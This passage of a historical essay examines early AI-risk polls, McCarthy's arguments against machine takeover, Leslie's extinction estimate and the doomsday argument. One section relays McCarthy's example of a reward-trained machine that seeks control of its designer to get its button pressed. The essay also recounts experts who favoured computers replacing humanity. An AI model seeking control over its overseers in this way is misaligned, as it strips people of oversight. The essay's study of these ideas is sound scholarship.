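Michie did not explain how he chose the sixty-seven respondents or how many other people received the form and did not reply. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and non-response could matter far more. If 200 people received the form and only these sixty-seven replied, the share of the whole group who saw more than a negligible risk could be anywhere from about 17 to 83 percent, depending on the views of the other 133. Powell found that Michie chose the conference participants mostly from among friends and fellow insiders.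 If he chose his respondents the same way, the poll records the views of a fairly small circle.

Michie wrote that an objective basis for predicting the development and social impact of machine intelligence would be desirable, but that "an objective basis is lacking at present". He thought that, at that point, people could only record samples of subjective opinion and list questions that better studies might pursue.

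Firschein and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure for their own forecasts, the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and may then revise their own. Forty-one AI experts took part, over three rounds. The researchers asked them when prototypes and commercial versions of various imagined products would appear, and whether the products' effects were likely and desirable. These questions were much more definite than Michie's, but the answers were still unreliable. For example, the experts expected that by the mid-1980s there would be a prototype typewriter that could take down normal speech with as few errors as a human typist, but this took about thirty years longer.

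The organisers acknowledged the method's weaknesses in IEEE Spectrum. The three rounds took about five hours of each expert's time, and some who disliked the approach answered half-heartedly. Modest authorities and boastful novices both rated themselves "moderately expert", so the organisers could not easily give more weight to those who knew most. Polls about machine takeover have the further problem that nobody has experienced a takeover, so it is unclear what would count as expertise.

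### McCarthy's reasons for not worrying

Michie published no reasons for the answers, but one participant in the Serbelloni meeting, John McCarthy, explained his reasoning beforehand. McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote to Michie on 21 April 1972 with the position he planned to take at the meeting. He thought people could probably make programs more intelligent than humans in every way, though this still needed fundamental discoveries and might take five years or five hundred. Like Good, he expected machines to pass quickly through the human level, because a program as intelligent as a man would become much more intelligent as soon as someone ran it on the next generation of computer.

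McCarthy nevertheless considered takeover unlikely, for two reasons. First, machines would not come to want freedom or power unless somebody went to the trouble of programming the complexity of human motivation into them. It would be easier and better to build machines that advise people how to reach their goals within set constraints. Second, people could devise safeguards to make sure they understood the consequences of a machine's advice before acting on it. He expected AI to improve that understanding.

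McCarthy's first reason only partly answers Wiener's 1960 argument, since Wiener's dangerous machine has no wish to rule. His second reason is an answer to Wiener, because people who understand a plan's consequences can reject it. But this depends on whether people could understand the plans of a machine far cleverer than themselves. McCarthy relied on the machine's help but, as with Good's docile machine, that help is useful only if the machine is already honest.

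McCarthy made an exception for one alternative way to reach AI, which was to build a system that improves itself without people understanding the improvements. He wrote that this might be dangerous without precautions. If the designer trains a machine by pressing a button whenever it does well, much like the pleasure key in Turing's 1951 talk, the machine learns to do whatever gets the button pressed. It can get the button pressed by pleasing the designer, but McCarthy pointed out that it "may find it easier to do this by controlling him".

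The example undercuts McCarthy's own argument about motives. The machine seeks control of its designer without being programmed to want power, because control is a good way to get the button pressed. Power could be useful in the same way for many other goals, but McCarthy did not draw this wider conclusion. He considered existing efforts of this kind too primitive to be dangerous, and thought the other route, understanding intelligence first and then programming it, was the most likely to succeed.

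His case for delay depended on the same assumption, that people would understand human-level AI before they built it. He argued that policy could wait because, by the time people understood such AI well enough to produce it, they would know far more about the consequences of each policy and could also ask the machine. But since the 1970s, as Powell notes, the field has largely abandoned the symbolic methods of McCarthy's generation for neural networks. These learn from examples, so their builders can produce an ability without first understanding how it works.

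McCarthy ended by doubting that the conference would be very useful, and warned that the participants might waste each other's time. The historian Margaret Boden later wrote that he had refused to go. Powell corrects this using the foundation's records, which list McCarthy as an expert speaker.

### Forecasting instead of action

Powell mainly criticizes the group for preferring forecasting to action. In a joint conclusion signed at the end of the meeting, its members acknowledged that computer science and automation already had increasingly important social consequences, but they called for no action and said that machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree". McCarthy held that it was "too early to speculate". Powell calls this disingenuous because the participants had spent five days speculating about risks and benefits, and because McCarthy's confidence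 in waiting was itself a speculation about what AI would be able to do.

The group can be defended in part, because the programs of 1972 could not have taken over anything, and rules written for symbolic systems might not have suited the neural networks that replaced them. This defence is weaker for fears that did not depend on the technique, such as ruthless international competition or the use of computers for surveillance and coercion. The group also did not have to choose between forecasting and preparing. Its members discussed countermeasures that included monitoring access to large databases, auditing computer programs and researching programs that could explain other programs. Firschein and colleagues suggested a review board, like those in medicine, that could set standards and recommend laws.

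Concerns about funding may also have affected what the group was willing to say. Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned a report on AI from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who wanted funding shifted from building robots to biomedical and industrial applications. He was especially critical of Michie's research. The council did not publish the report until 1973, but Michie already knew it would be critical when he set the conference's final agenda. In April 1971 he had planned to discuss threats such as unemployment and military dangers. Green's outline of the meeting gave about as much space to benefits as to threats, and the benefits included computer aids for artists and a "major (overwhelming)" contribution to science.

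Powell concludes only that the Lighthill report might have influenced this change, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The report's effect on the poll is even harder to guess. Researchers who feared for their grants had a reason to call takeover a negligible risk, but they also had a reason to present their field as powerful. The Americans among the sixty-seven computer scientists did not depend on Lighthill's opinion for their grants.

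The criticism applies least to Michie. After the meeting he asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the social implications of machine intelligence, against the advice of Balfour, who saw little support for the idea among the others. He tried to bring the group together again, along with historians and politicians, at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money and participants.

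## John Leslie's 30 percent and the dangers it covers

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, gave the risk of human extinction as a percentage, whereas Michie's respondents chose among three words to rate the risk of machine takeover. In *The End of the World* (Leslie, 1996), he was inclined to call humanity's chance of surviving the next five hundred years "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". The other 30 percent covers extinction from every cause, including nuclear war, plagues, pollution and exploding stars as well as computers, so it is not an estimate of the risk from AI.

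### The figure in its different versions

Leslie put the chance that humanity survives the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which makes the risk 30 percent or more. Joy kept the "or more" but left out the five centuries. Bostrom kept the period, but he wrote in a 2006 article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that the risk "exceeds 30%", and Bostrom (2009) put it at exactly 30 percent. Both of Bostrom's versions sound firmer than Leslie's, which reported only what he felt inclined to say.

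Leslie gave a higher figure a month before the book came out. In *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), published in Times Higher Education on 16 February 1996, he wrote that he had at first put the risk over five centuries at about 5 percent. He then raised this to 40 percent because of the doomsday argument, which treats our early place in human history as evidence that humanity will not last long.

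The book's 30 percent also starts from a 5 percent risk based on the dangers alone, which Leslie raised to 30 because of the doomsday argument. He explained this privately to the philosopher Quentin Smith, who reported it in a note to *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (Smith, 1998). Leslie said he went no higher because he believed the universe may well be indeterministic, meaning that its present state does not fully settle its future, and he thought this weakened the argument. The February article does not mention indeterminism, so its 40 percent may be his estimate without that discount. He may also have simply been more pessimistic that month.

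In either version, most of the estimated risk comes from the doomsday argument, and only 5 percentage points come from the dangers Leslie had examined. Without that argument, the estimate is 5 percent over five centuries, or about 1 percent per century if the risk is constant.

Leslie returned to the subject at least three times. In the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999), he wrote that humans "may well have a good chance" of surviving the next five centuries, despite the dangers and the doomsday argument. In *'Doom soon' scenarios* (Leslie, 2002), another article for Times Higher Education, he gave a new percentage for a much longer period. The abstract of *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (Leslie, 2010) contains no percentage.

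| Statement | Risk from the dangers alone | After the doomsday argument | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article, February 1996 | 5% | 40% | Five centuries |
| Book, 1996, as Leslie explained it to Smith | 5% | 30% | Five centuries |
| Abstract, 1999 | No figure | "A good chance" of survival | Five centuries |
| Article, 2002 | About 20% | Early extinction is "quite probably" coming | Millions of years |
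| Abstract, 2010 | No figure | The chance of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high" | Not fixed |

The 20 percent of 2002 is four times the 5 percent of 1996, but it covers a period thousands of times longer. If the risk stayed at 5 percent for every five centuries, humanity's chance of survival would fall below 80 percent after about 2,200 years and be practically zero long before a million years had passed. The two figures are consistent only if the danger is concentrated early in the period. For example, a 5 percent risk in the first five centuries and a 16 percent risk over all later ones would give a survival chance of 0.95 × 0.84, or about 80 percent. Leslie had reason to expect this pattern because he thought that a surviving humanity would spread through the galaxy, where most disasters could not reach everyone.

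Leslie's gloomy wording in 2002 is also milder than it sounds, because he defined "soon" as early enough that colonisation of the galaxy would scarcely have begun, and he thought colonising it might take 600,000 years. He added that extinction could well come within the next few centuries, but did not repeat or revise his 30 percent figure for the next five centuries.

### The dangers behind the 5 percent

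Leslie called the 5 percent a "guesstimate", though one he had not pulled out of thin air. He had surveyed the dangers in the book's first two chapters. Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, reproduced Leslie's list in a review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996):

| Group | Dangers |
|---|---|
| Already well recognised | Nuclear, biological and chemical war; loss of the ozone layer; the greenhouse effect; pollution; disease |
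| Natural, often overlooked | Volcanoes; asteroids and comets; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other huge explosions in space; unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
| Man-made, often overlooked | Unwillingness to raise children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; failure of some other technology that people had come to depend on; a new big bang made in a laboratory; an all-destroying change in the state of space; extraterrestrials; something unknown |
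| From philosophy | Some religious ideas; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism (the view that morality is only about reducing suffering); the prisoner's dilemma (in which each side gains by acting selfishly, though both would do better by cooperating) |

The February article explains many of these dangers. Leslie wrote that nuclear bombs remained after the Soviet Union collapsed, that the danger of accidental war might be higher than ever, and that the weapons were spreading even to poor nations. He also wrote that genetic engineers could now make essentially new diseases for use in war, and that an aggressor's own vaccines might fail. By 2002 he considered biological warfare the most likely cause of early human extinction. He pointed to a modified mousepox virus that Australian researchers had created by mistake, which killed every mouse it infected.

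The environmental dangers involve chains of effects. Damage to the ozone layer would expose plants and animals to more ultraviolet light, and Leslie worried especially about ocean phytoplankton. Warming could release methane from the land and the continental shelves, and the methane would cause more warming. He complained that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, had set aside worst-case estimates to reach a consensus. The worst cases matter most for extinction because moderate warming would leave many survivors.

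Leslie's discussion of disease shows that a disaster could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. He recalled that when the rabbit disease myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed all but two in every 1,000 infected rabbits, and he asked whether something similar might happen to humans. But if a disease that deadly had infected all of the roughly 5.7 billion people alive in 1996, more than 11 million would have survived.

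Falling birth rates raise the same difficulty. Reilly (1998) reports in *The Long View* that Leslie said humanity would be extinct by 2400 if the whole world had Germany's birth rate. That rate was then about 1.3 children per woman, which makes each generation a little over 60 percent as large as the one before. After thirteen generations of thirty years, 5.7 billion people would shrink to roughly ten million, who could still decide to have more children.

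Some of the physics experiments on Leslie's list would leave no survivors if they went wrong. A vacuum metastability disaster could happen if the field that fills space is like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside. A violent enough collision in a particle accelerator would knock the field out of its hollow, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying the Earth and then the galaxy. In 1996 Leslie reported that some physicists expected to reach the necessary energies within two centuries. In 2002 he admitted that the danger might be illusory, and that cosmic rays already harmlessly reached energies perhaps several million times higher than accelerators could. Reilly thought it "pretty clear that the danger is chimerical".

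Genetic engineering and nanotechnology could each produce something that multiplies out of control. Leslie imagined "green scum", a modified organism that chokes out everything else, and "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that do the same. He thought the machines were probably two or three centuries away.

The philosophical dangers are indirect. Leslie objected to philosophers who treat ethics as merely a way of reducing conflicts between people who exist. On their view, people who would never be born if the ozone layer were lost have no right to be born, so extinction wrongs none of them. He wrote that such doctrines would threaten humanity's survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". The doctrines would make the other disasters more likely by weakening the case for preventing them.

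Leslie did not give any of these dangers its own probability in the article. Bracewell mentions "separate probabilities" in the book, but neither he nor the other reviewers quote one.

### Leslie on computers

"Disasters connected with computers" is one of twenty-three numbered dangers in the book's list. In the February article, Leslie gave computers a single paragraph, which describes three dangers.

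The first danger is that computers control nuclear weapons "to a degree kept secret from us". This worry was already familiar. Borning (1987) described several times when the early warning system of NORAD, the North American air defence command, had falsely reported incoming Soviet missiles, and asked whether a computer failure on either side could start a war. John Allemang, reviewing *The End of the World* in Quill and Quire, praised Leslie's material on false alarms as detailed and up to date. The danger does not depend on intelligent machines, and a war that began this way would also count as a nuclear war, which Leslie lists separately.

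Leslie's second worry was that increasingly important information systems "might break down catastrophically". In reply to a criticism from Smith, he cited press reports about the millennium bug, a fault in programs that stored years as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. The most extreme forecasts in those reports were that 45,000 large computers would crash and paralyse whole societies. The American defence department had warned that some weapon systems could run out of control. But the date passed with only minor failures. Even before then, the forecasts were poor support for Leslie's case, because paralysing whole societies would not cause extinction unless it set off something worse, such as a nuclear war or a worldwide famine.

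Only the third danger involves artificial intelligence. Leslie reported that people working on AI often expected computers to overtake humans during the twenty-first century. Several suggested that it might then be good if computers replaced "absolutely all of us", since the computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. He added that at least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and that the computers "might soon be working towards it themselves". Leslie named nobody, but the description fits Moravec's views well.

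In this account, the danger comes mainly from people who want humanity to be replaced. The article does not mention Good's intelligence explosion or Wiener's machine that carries out a badly chosen goal. Leslie suggested that computers might come to seek our replacement, but he did not explain why they would, or how a few enthusiasts could bring it about against everyone else's wishes. His evidence shows that some experts would welcome the outcome and can be expected to resist it less, but it does little to show whether the outcome will happen.

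Leslie counted replacement by computers as extinction, however successful the computers were. He thought it "far from clear" that computers would ever be truly conscious, however smart they became, and he held that without consciousness they could not have lives worth living. Good had made a similar point with his "zombie world", but Leslie added a practical worry that, if AI researchers were mistaken about machine consciousness, "bad philosophy" might be leading them to work for a future in which nobody was left to enjoy anything.

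How much weight Leslie gave computers is unclear. In the February article he wrote that full-sized computers "are what pose the main threat in the near future". He probably meant that they were a more urgent problem than the highly miniaturised computers inside nanotechnology, since the sentence contrasts the two and follows his remark that grey goo was probably two or three centuries away. The sentence could also mean that he ranked computers above nuclear war, but even then the threat from computers includes accidental nuclear war and failing information systems as well as AI.

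His later writing supports the weaker reading. In the 1999 abstract, "computers replacing humans entirely" is one item in a long list that also includes nanotechnology and dangerous physics experiments. The 2002 article does not mention computers as a danger. Leslie chose to discuss only three dangers there, so the omission does not show that he had stopped worrying about AI. But he did name biological warfare as the most likely cause of extinction.

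These remarks put a rough ceiling on AI's share of the risk. The whole survey of dangers gave 5 percent over five centuries. If Leslie already thought in 1996 that biological warfare was more likely than AI to end humanity, AI could make up at most half of that total, or 2.5 percent. The total also covers more than twenty other dangers, so he probably had a much smaller figure in mind, if he had thought about AI's share at all.

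### From a list of dangers to one number

Leslie did not show how he got from the survey to 5 percent. According to Bracewell, Leslie decided against combining the separate risks mathematically on the grounds that the total "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". This is a good reason not to add large risks together, but there is a standard way to combine them that never exceeds 100 percent. If the dangers are independent, humanity survives only by escaping every one of them, so

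total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the risk from the first danger, p₂ the risk from the second, and so on. Three risks of 40 percent add up to 120 percent, but by this formula they combine to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. Bracewell pointed out that actuaries do such calculations routinely, year by year, for people who face several risks of death. He complained that after so much discussion of technical risk assessment, Leslie had told readers merely what he felt inclined to say.

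Bracewell was right about the mathematics, but an actuary starts from records of millions of deaths. Leslie had no such records, so he would have had to guess every number in the formula. He would also have had to allow for connections between the dangers. In 2002 he remarked that a collapsing environment could increase the temptation to go to war. Two risks of 10 percent combine to 19 percent if they are independent, but to only 10 percent if neither disaster ever happens without the other. No survey of known hazards could supply a figure for "something unknown", which appears on the list twice. A single overall judgment can at least make some allowance for these problems.

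Separate guesses would still have been a useful check. If twenty-three dangers share a total of 5 percent, each has a risk of only about 0.2 percent on average. The dangers Leslie describes in alarming terms could still carry risks this low, because a disaster might not happen, and might not kill everybody if it did. For example, if there is a 20 percent chance of a major nuclear war within five centuries, and a 1 percent chance that such a war would kill everybody, the risk of extinction from nuclear war is 0.2 percent. Because Leslie didn't give such numbers, a reader who thinks the total should be 1 percent or 15 percent has no particular step to dispute.

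Nobody can update Leslie's estimate either, because he did not break it down by danger. In 1996 he warned that efforts to limit ozone-destroying gases were running into difficulties. Countries have since phased out most of those gases and the ozone layer has begun to recover, so his total should presumably fall, but we can't tell by how much. Anyone who thinks that progress in AI since 1996 should raise the total has the same problem.

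Other reviewers disagreed about the quality of the survey. Reilly called the book "a bit of a mess" and complained that Leslie piled up scenarios with little attention to their order or plausibility. He found most of this material derivative and preferred the chapters on ethics. Allemang noted that Leslie treated exploding stars and nanotechnology with the same respect as philosophical arguments, but thought him most accessible when surveying the risks. Richard Lubbock was more enthusiastic in *The Odds on Doomsday*, crediting the book with moving the end of humanity out of fantasy and into "the world of logic, numbers, and possibilities for intelligent action", although Leslie's 30 percent estimate began as a guess.

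Philosophers concentrated on the doomsday argument. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Doom soon?* (Tännsjö, 1997), sympathised with the main thrust of the book, and neither of his two objections concerned the survey of dangers. Mark Greenberg rejected the doomsday argument at length in *Apocalypse Not Just Now* (London Review of Books, 1999), but he also explained why so much depends on the survey. The argument does not produce a probability by itself, because it is only a reason to revise upwards the best estimate people can make from all the ordinary evidence. Leslie could have defended a starting figure of 1 percent or 10 percent from the same list of dangers, and his final figure would have changed with it.

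## The doomsday argument and how it raised Leslie's figure

Leslie raised his estimate from 5 percent to 30 or 40 percent because of where we come in the order of human births, without adding any new dangers to his list. In his February 1996 article, he estimated that about one in ten of all humans born so far were still alive. If humanity died out within a century or so, people alive in 1996 would have had a fairly ordinary place in its history. If it survived for many more centuries at its present size, perhaps only one human in 10,000 would have lived when they did, and if it colonised the galaxy, maybe fewer than one in ten million. Leslie thought we should be reluctant to believe we are so exceptional when we can easily believe instead that some disaster will soon end the human race.

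The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of this argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. According to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, Leslie first put it in print in 1989, working from rumours about Carter's version. J. Richard Gott of Princeton came up with his own version and published it in *Nature* in 1993. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter (2004) stated the rule behind the argument, which is that people should consider themselves equally likely to be any of the comparable observers before they take account of where and when they live. He concluded that we are unlikely to have been born exceptionally early in the history of our civilisation.

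### Balls in an urn

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, explains the mathematics with two identical-looking urns. One contains ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards. You draw a ball at random from one of the urns and get number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the draw favours the small urn by a likelihood ratio of 100,000. If the urns were equally likely to begin with, the chance that you drew from the small one is now 99.999 percent.

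The doomsday argument replaces the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, writes its key assumption as

P(your birth rank is r, if n people ever live) = 1/n when n ≥ r, and 0 otherwise

In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) compares two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Someone alive around the year 2000 has a birth rank of about 60 billion, which is possible under both hypotheses but a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion. By Bayes's rule, a person who gave the smaller total a 5 percent chance before considering their birth rank should then give it about 98 percent.

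A birth rank can be evidence if it is more probable under one hypothesis than another, as with ball number 7. This answers the common objection that nothing follows from having a particular rank because every rank is improbable. The rank doesn't have to be strikingly early, either. If a hat contains either 20 or 40 names and yours comes out 20th, that favours 20 names, even though 20th is the middle of 40.

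The argument only revises a prior, so the same thousandfold shift would raise a one-in-a-million probability of an early end to about one in a thousand.

### Gott's version

Gott's version needs no prior. He reasoned that if nothing is special about the moment you observe something, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime, so there is a 95 percent chance that it falls in the middle 95 percent. At the start of that stretch, 2.5 percent of the lifetime has passed and 39 times as much remains. At the end, only 1/39 as much remains as has passed. So, with 95 percent confidence, the thing's remaining lifetime is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age.

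Gott's favourite example was the Berlin Wall, which he first saw in 1969, when it was about eight years old. His method gave the Wall an even chance of lasting between about 3 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after he first saw it. *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* (Sober, 2003) reports that, for a human race 200,000 years old, the method's 95 percent range is 5,100 to 7.8 million more years.

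That reassuring range depends on measuring humanity's age in years. Bostrom argues for counting births instead, because the population has grown so much that most people have lived late in the history of the species. With 60 billion births so far, the 95 percent range is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births. In general, the chance that humanity ends before the ratio of future to past births reaches r is r/(1 + r). If the population levels out at 12 billion people who each live 80 years, 150 million people will be born every year, and humanity will have a 75 percent chance of ending within 1,200 years.

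Applying the same formula to Leslie's five centuries, which Gott did not do, gives a risk of about 56 percent if one counts births and about 0.25 percent if one counts years. The first figure is more than two hundred times the second.

Gott's method also ignores everything else we know. Bostrom imagines a terrorist who has packed detonators to blow up Stonehenge tonight. The terrorist would be foolish to expect Stonehenge to last at least another hundred years just because it has stood for thousands. Gott could restrict the method to cases where we have no other information, but then it would not apply to humanity, because we know a good deal about the dangers we face.

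*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, a 2026 paper, observes that Gott's approach leads to effectively the same conclusions as most Bayesian analyses. The conclusions match exactly if the prior gives every doubling of the total human population the same probability. Gott's version is therefore equivalent to Leslie's with that prior built in. Leslie based his own prior on his survey of nuclear war, disease and the other dangers, which Gott's calculation does not use.

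### The size of Leslie's shift

Leslie stated where he started and where he finished, but not the likelihood ratio between them. It can be reconstructed. A prior of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. The article's 40 percent is odds of 2 to 3, so the ratio must be about 12.7, and the book's 30 percent is odds of 3 to 7, which requires about 8.1. The ratios that follow from Leslie's own description of our place in history are far larger:

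| Reconstruction, starting from 5 percent | Likelihood ratio | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio implied by the book's figure | 8.1 | 30% |
| Ratio implied by the article's figure | 12.7 | 40% |
| We are one in ten if extinction is early, one in 10,000 if it is late | 1,000 | 98% |
| We are one in ten if extinction is early, one in ten million if it is late | 1,000,000 | 99.998% |

The one-in-ten figure is strictly correct only if humanity ends almost at once. If humanity lasted five centuries at 130 million births a year, roughly the rate of the 1990s, about 125 billion people would have lived in all, and those alive in 1996 would be about one in 22. The third row's ratio would then be about 460 and the risk 96 percent, so this correction hardly matters.

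Leslie must have discounted the doomsday argument heavily, because the long future in his article included colonising the whole galaxy, which he thought could take a few million years. A ratio of 8.1 fits a much shorter future, in which the total number of people ever born reaches about a trillion after some 7,000 years at the birth rate of the 1990s. A ratio of 12.7 fits a future of about 12,000 years at the same birth rate.

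### An unsettled future

Leslie accepted one reason for such a discount, that the universe may be indeterministic. An urn's contents are fixed before anyone draws from it, but if the future is open, the number of humans who will ever live is not yet settled. Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, quotes a 1993 paper in which Leslie called this a "potentially much stronger objection".

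Franceschi changes the urn to show why it matters. He builds on William Eckhardt's objection that nobody can randomly select from people who are not yet born. The urn starts with ten balls, numbered 1 to 10. Depending on a coin toss, the experimenter may add another 990 later, but you must draw before then. You draw number 5. The chance of that was one in ten whichever way the coin fell, so you have learned nothing about the final number of balls. If human history is like this second urn, Leslie's 5 percent should stay at 5 percent.

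Leslie did not publish a calculation of the discount, but a weighted average shows its approximate size. If he saw a 27 percent chance that the argument applies at full strength, which would make the risk 98 percent, and a 73 percent chance that it does not apply at all, which would leave the risk at 5 percent, the average is 30 percent. For an average of 40 percent, the chance that it applies would have to be 38 percent. On this reconstruction, he thought the argument probably fails, but it still raised his estimate sixfold, from 5 to 30 percent.

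Leslie's confidence in the argument seems to have weakened later. His 1999 abstract mentions a "weakened form" of it for a world that is probably indeterministic. In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008), he conceded that in such a world the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion. Bostrom rejected this discount for indeterminism in a footnote, without giving a reason there.

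*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* offers a more principled way to reach a moderate figure. It proposes that birth rank can be evidence about which theory of the world is true, but not about the outcome of a chance event under a known theory. Suppose that a fraction x of all species like ours die out after 200 billion births, and the rest continue to 200 trillion. If we knew x, our early birth rank would not change our estimate of the risk of early extinction. If we do not know x, our early rank favours theories in which x is high, because those contain fewer late-born people. Each value of x gains weight in proportion to 1/(1000 − 999x).

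The result depends on how a person's belief about x is spread out. For someone who starts with an average of 50 percent, the standard urn calculation gives 99.9 percent, but the paper's four sample priors give 66, 86, 95 and 97 percent. If the same formula is applied to Leslie's starting point of 5 percent, someone who thinks x is probably a few percent (a prior proportional to (1 − x)¹⁸) moves only to 5.3 percent, while someone who thinks either nearly all such species die early or nearly none do (a prior proportional to x^−0.95 × (1 − x)^−0.05) moves to 29 percent. The second result is very close to Leslie's, but there is no sign that he reasoned this way.

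### Counting existence as evidence

Another way to block the shift is to treat our existence as evidence. A world with more people has more "slots to be born into", as Bostrom put it in 1996, so anyone who exists has some reason to think that there are many people. He called this the self-indication axiom, now better known as the self-indication assumption.

Leslie's odds of 1 to 19 for early extinction illustrate its effect. If a long history would contain a thousand times as many people as a short one, your existence favours the long history by a factor of 1,000, and the odds of early extinction fall to 1 to 19,000. Your early birth rank then favours the short history by the same factor, which brings the odds back to 1 to 19.

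Dennis Dieks, a Dutch philosopher of physics, first proposed the idea in 1992. Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994) that the two effects cancel exactly. Carter, Leslie and Gott sent them long replies and continued to disagree. In 1999 the philosophers Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock reached the same result by what Bostrom calls the "disembodied souls approach" in his annotated list *Preprint archive*. If souls were waiting for bodies, each would be more likely to get one in a world with more bodies.

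Leslie replied that there are no such souls. Suppose God tosses a coin, creating ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. Leslie held that after finding that you exist, you should still consider heads and tails equally likely, because merely possible people don't find anything, and you could not have found that you didn't exist.

Bostrom tested this reply with a thought experiment about four buildings with a hundred floors each. Three have a sleeper on every floor, and the fourth has sleepers only on its lowest three floors. The experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. You wake and find you are on the second floor. A doomsday-style calculation starts with odds of 3 to 1 that your building is full, multiplies them by 3/100, and gives an 8 percent chance that it is full. But if the experimenter repeats this many times, three quarters of the people who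 wake on a second floor will be in full buildings, so anyone who bet on 8 percent would lose money.

Leslie accepted the 75 percent figure for repeated trials but not for a single one, and humanity has only one history. Bostrom answered that the result depends on how many observers exist whatever the outcome, not on the number of trials. If there are many such outsiders, for example on other planets, he argued, then being human rather than one of them is evidence that there are many humans, which counteracts the doomsday shift even without the self-indication assumption. In a 2006 paper, Joshua Knobe, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin reached the related conclusion that, in an infinite universe full of civilisations, the argument applies only to things that change the average lifetime of all civilisations. It could raise the estimated risk from a technology that every civilisation eventually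 invents, but not from a conflict specific to Earth.

The self-indication assumption also has an awkward consequence, which Bostrom illustrated with a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. As they prepare a decisive experiment, the philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Olum (2002), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, accepted this reasoning and defended the assumption. But he suggested that a theory may deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would remove the basis for the philosopher's confidence. The same penalty applied to long human histories would bring the doomsday shift back, so Olum would need a reason to penalise large universes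 but not long futures. Ćirković (2001), in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, concluded that anyone who wants to escape the doomsday argument must find another way.

### Who counts as human

The calculation also requires a reference class, the group from which you treat yourself as a random draw. Leslie thought it was largely up to us whether to include Neanderthals, descendants with redesigned brains, or thinking machines. In passages of his book that Bostrom quotes, he wrote that there would be nothing wrong with counting descendants who had three arms or "godlike intelligence", or with leaving them out. The choice would change the question being asked, just as it would if you were estimating the number of red balls in an urn and had to decide which shades count as red.

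Some reference classes give absurd answers. If you count only people born on or after the day you were born, you are extraordinarily early in the class and should expect the world to end almost at once. Leslie, following a suggestion from Carter, said that a suitable prior avoids this result, because the chance that humanity would end in the week of your birth was tiny to begin with.

Bostrom replied that no single prior can correct for every choice of reference class. Someone might give humanity a 25 percent chance of ending before 2100 and expect people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA to last exactly as long as humanity does. The 25 percent prior then applies to both classes, but the second had no members before 1953. Using invented totals, if 75 billion humans will have lived by 2100, against 1.05 trillion in a long future, the ratio is 14 and the risk rises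 to 82 percent. If 10 billion people will have known about the discovery by 2100, against a trillion in a long future, the ratio is 100 and the risk rises to 97 percent, so the two classes give incompatible probabilities for the same event.

Leslie also argued in his defence that the choice would make little difference over the next few centuries. He presumed that people were unlikely in that time to transfer human thought to machines in a way that would lead them to call the machines human. Bostrom pointed out that many people who had thought seriously about the matter, including Moravec and Kurzweil, expected machines with human-level thought in the first half of the twenty-first century.

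If our successors belong to a different reference class, even a sound doomsday argument might show only that they will replace humans before vastly more humans are born. The argument is also compatible with a very long future with a small population. Carter described the alternatives as a catastrophe fairly soon or a gradual decline in numbers, which would have to begin even sooner but could last much longer.

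### Greenberg's charge of illusion

Mark Greenberg, in the London Review of Books, attacked the comparison with urns and called the argument a case of "probabilistic illusion". He pointed out that a draw from an urn favours the smaller number only if every ball has an equal chance of selection and the ball you drew would have been there even if there were fewer balls. Suppose an urn contains either balls 1 to 100 or some unknown ten of them. Drawing ball 3 is then no evidence that there are only ten balls. The chance of drawing it is one in a hundred either way, because if there are only ten balls, number 3 probably isn't among them.

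Greenberg argued that human beings cannot meet both conditions. If you could have had any birth rank in a long history, you would probably not have existed in a short one. But if the first 100 billion people would have been the same individuals in either case, you were certain to be one of them, and your being here early does not favour a short history. Leslie answered that the only relevant probability is that of finding yourself in the twentieth century, given that you were born human. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, Leslie retreated to the claim that a vast future population would still make us exceptionally early. Greenberg replied that if you could not have been born later, this amounts to assuming that the future population will be small, which is what Leslie was trying to prove.

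The first half of Greenberg's dilemma is close to the self-indication assumption, because it makes a person's chance of existing depend on how many people there are. The second half resembles a position that Carter attributed in 2004 to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who also rejected the doomsday argument. On that view, a person assigns zero prior probability to being anyone else. Carter objected that this draws an artificial line between oneself and other plainly comparable observers.

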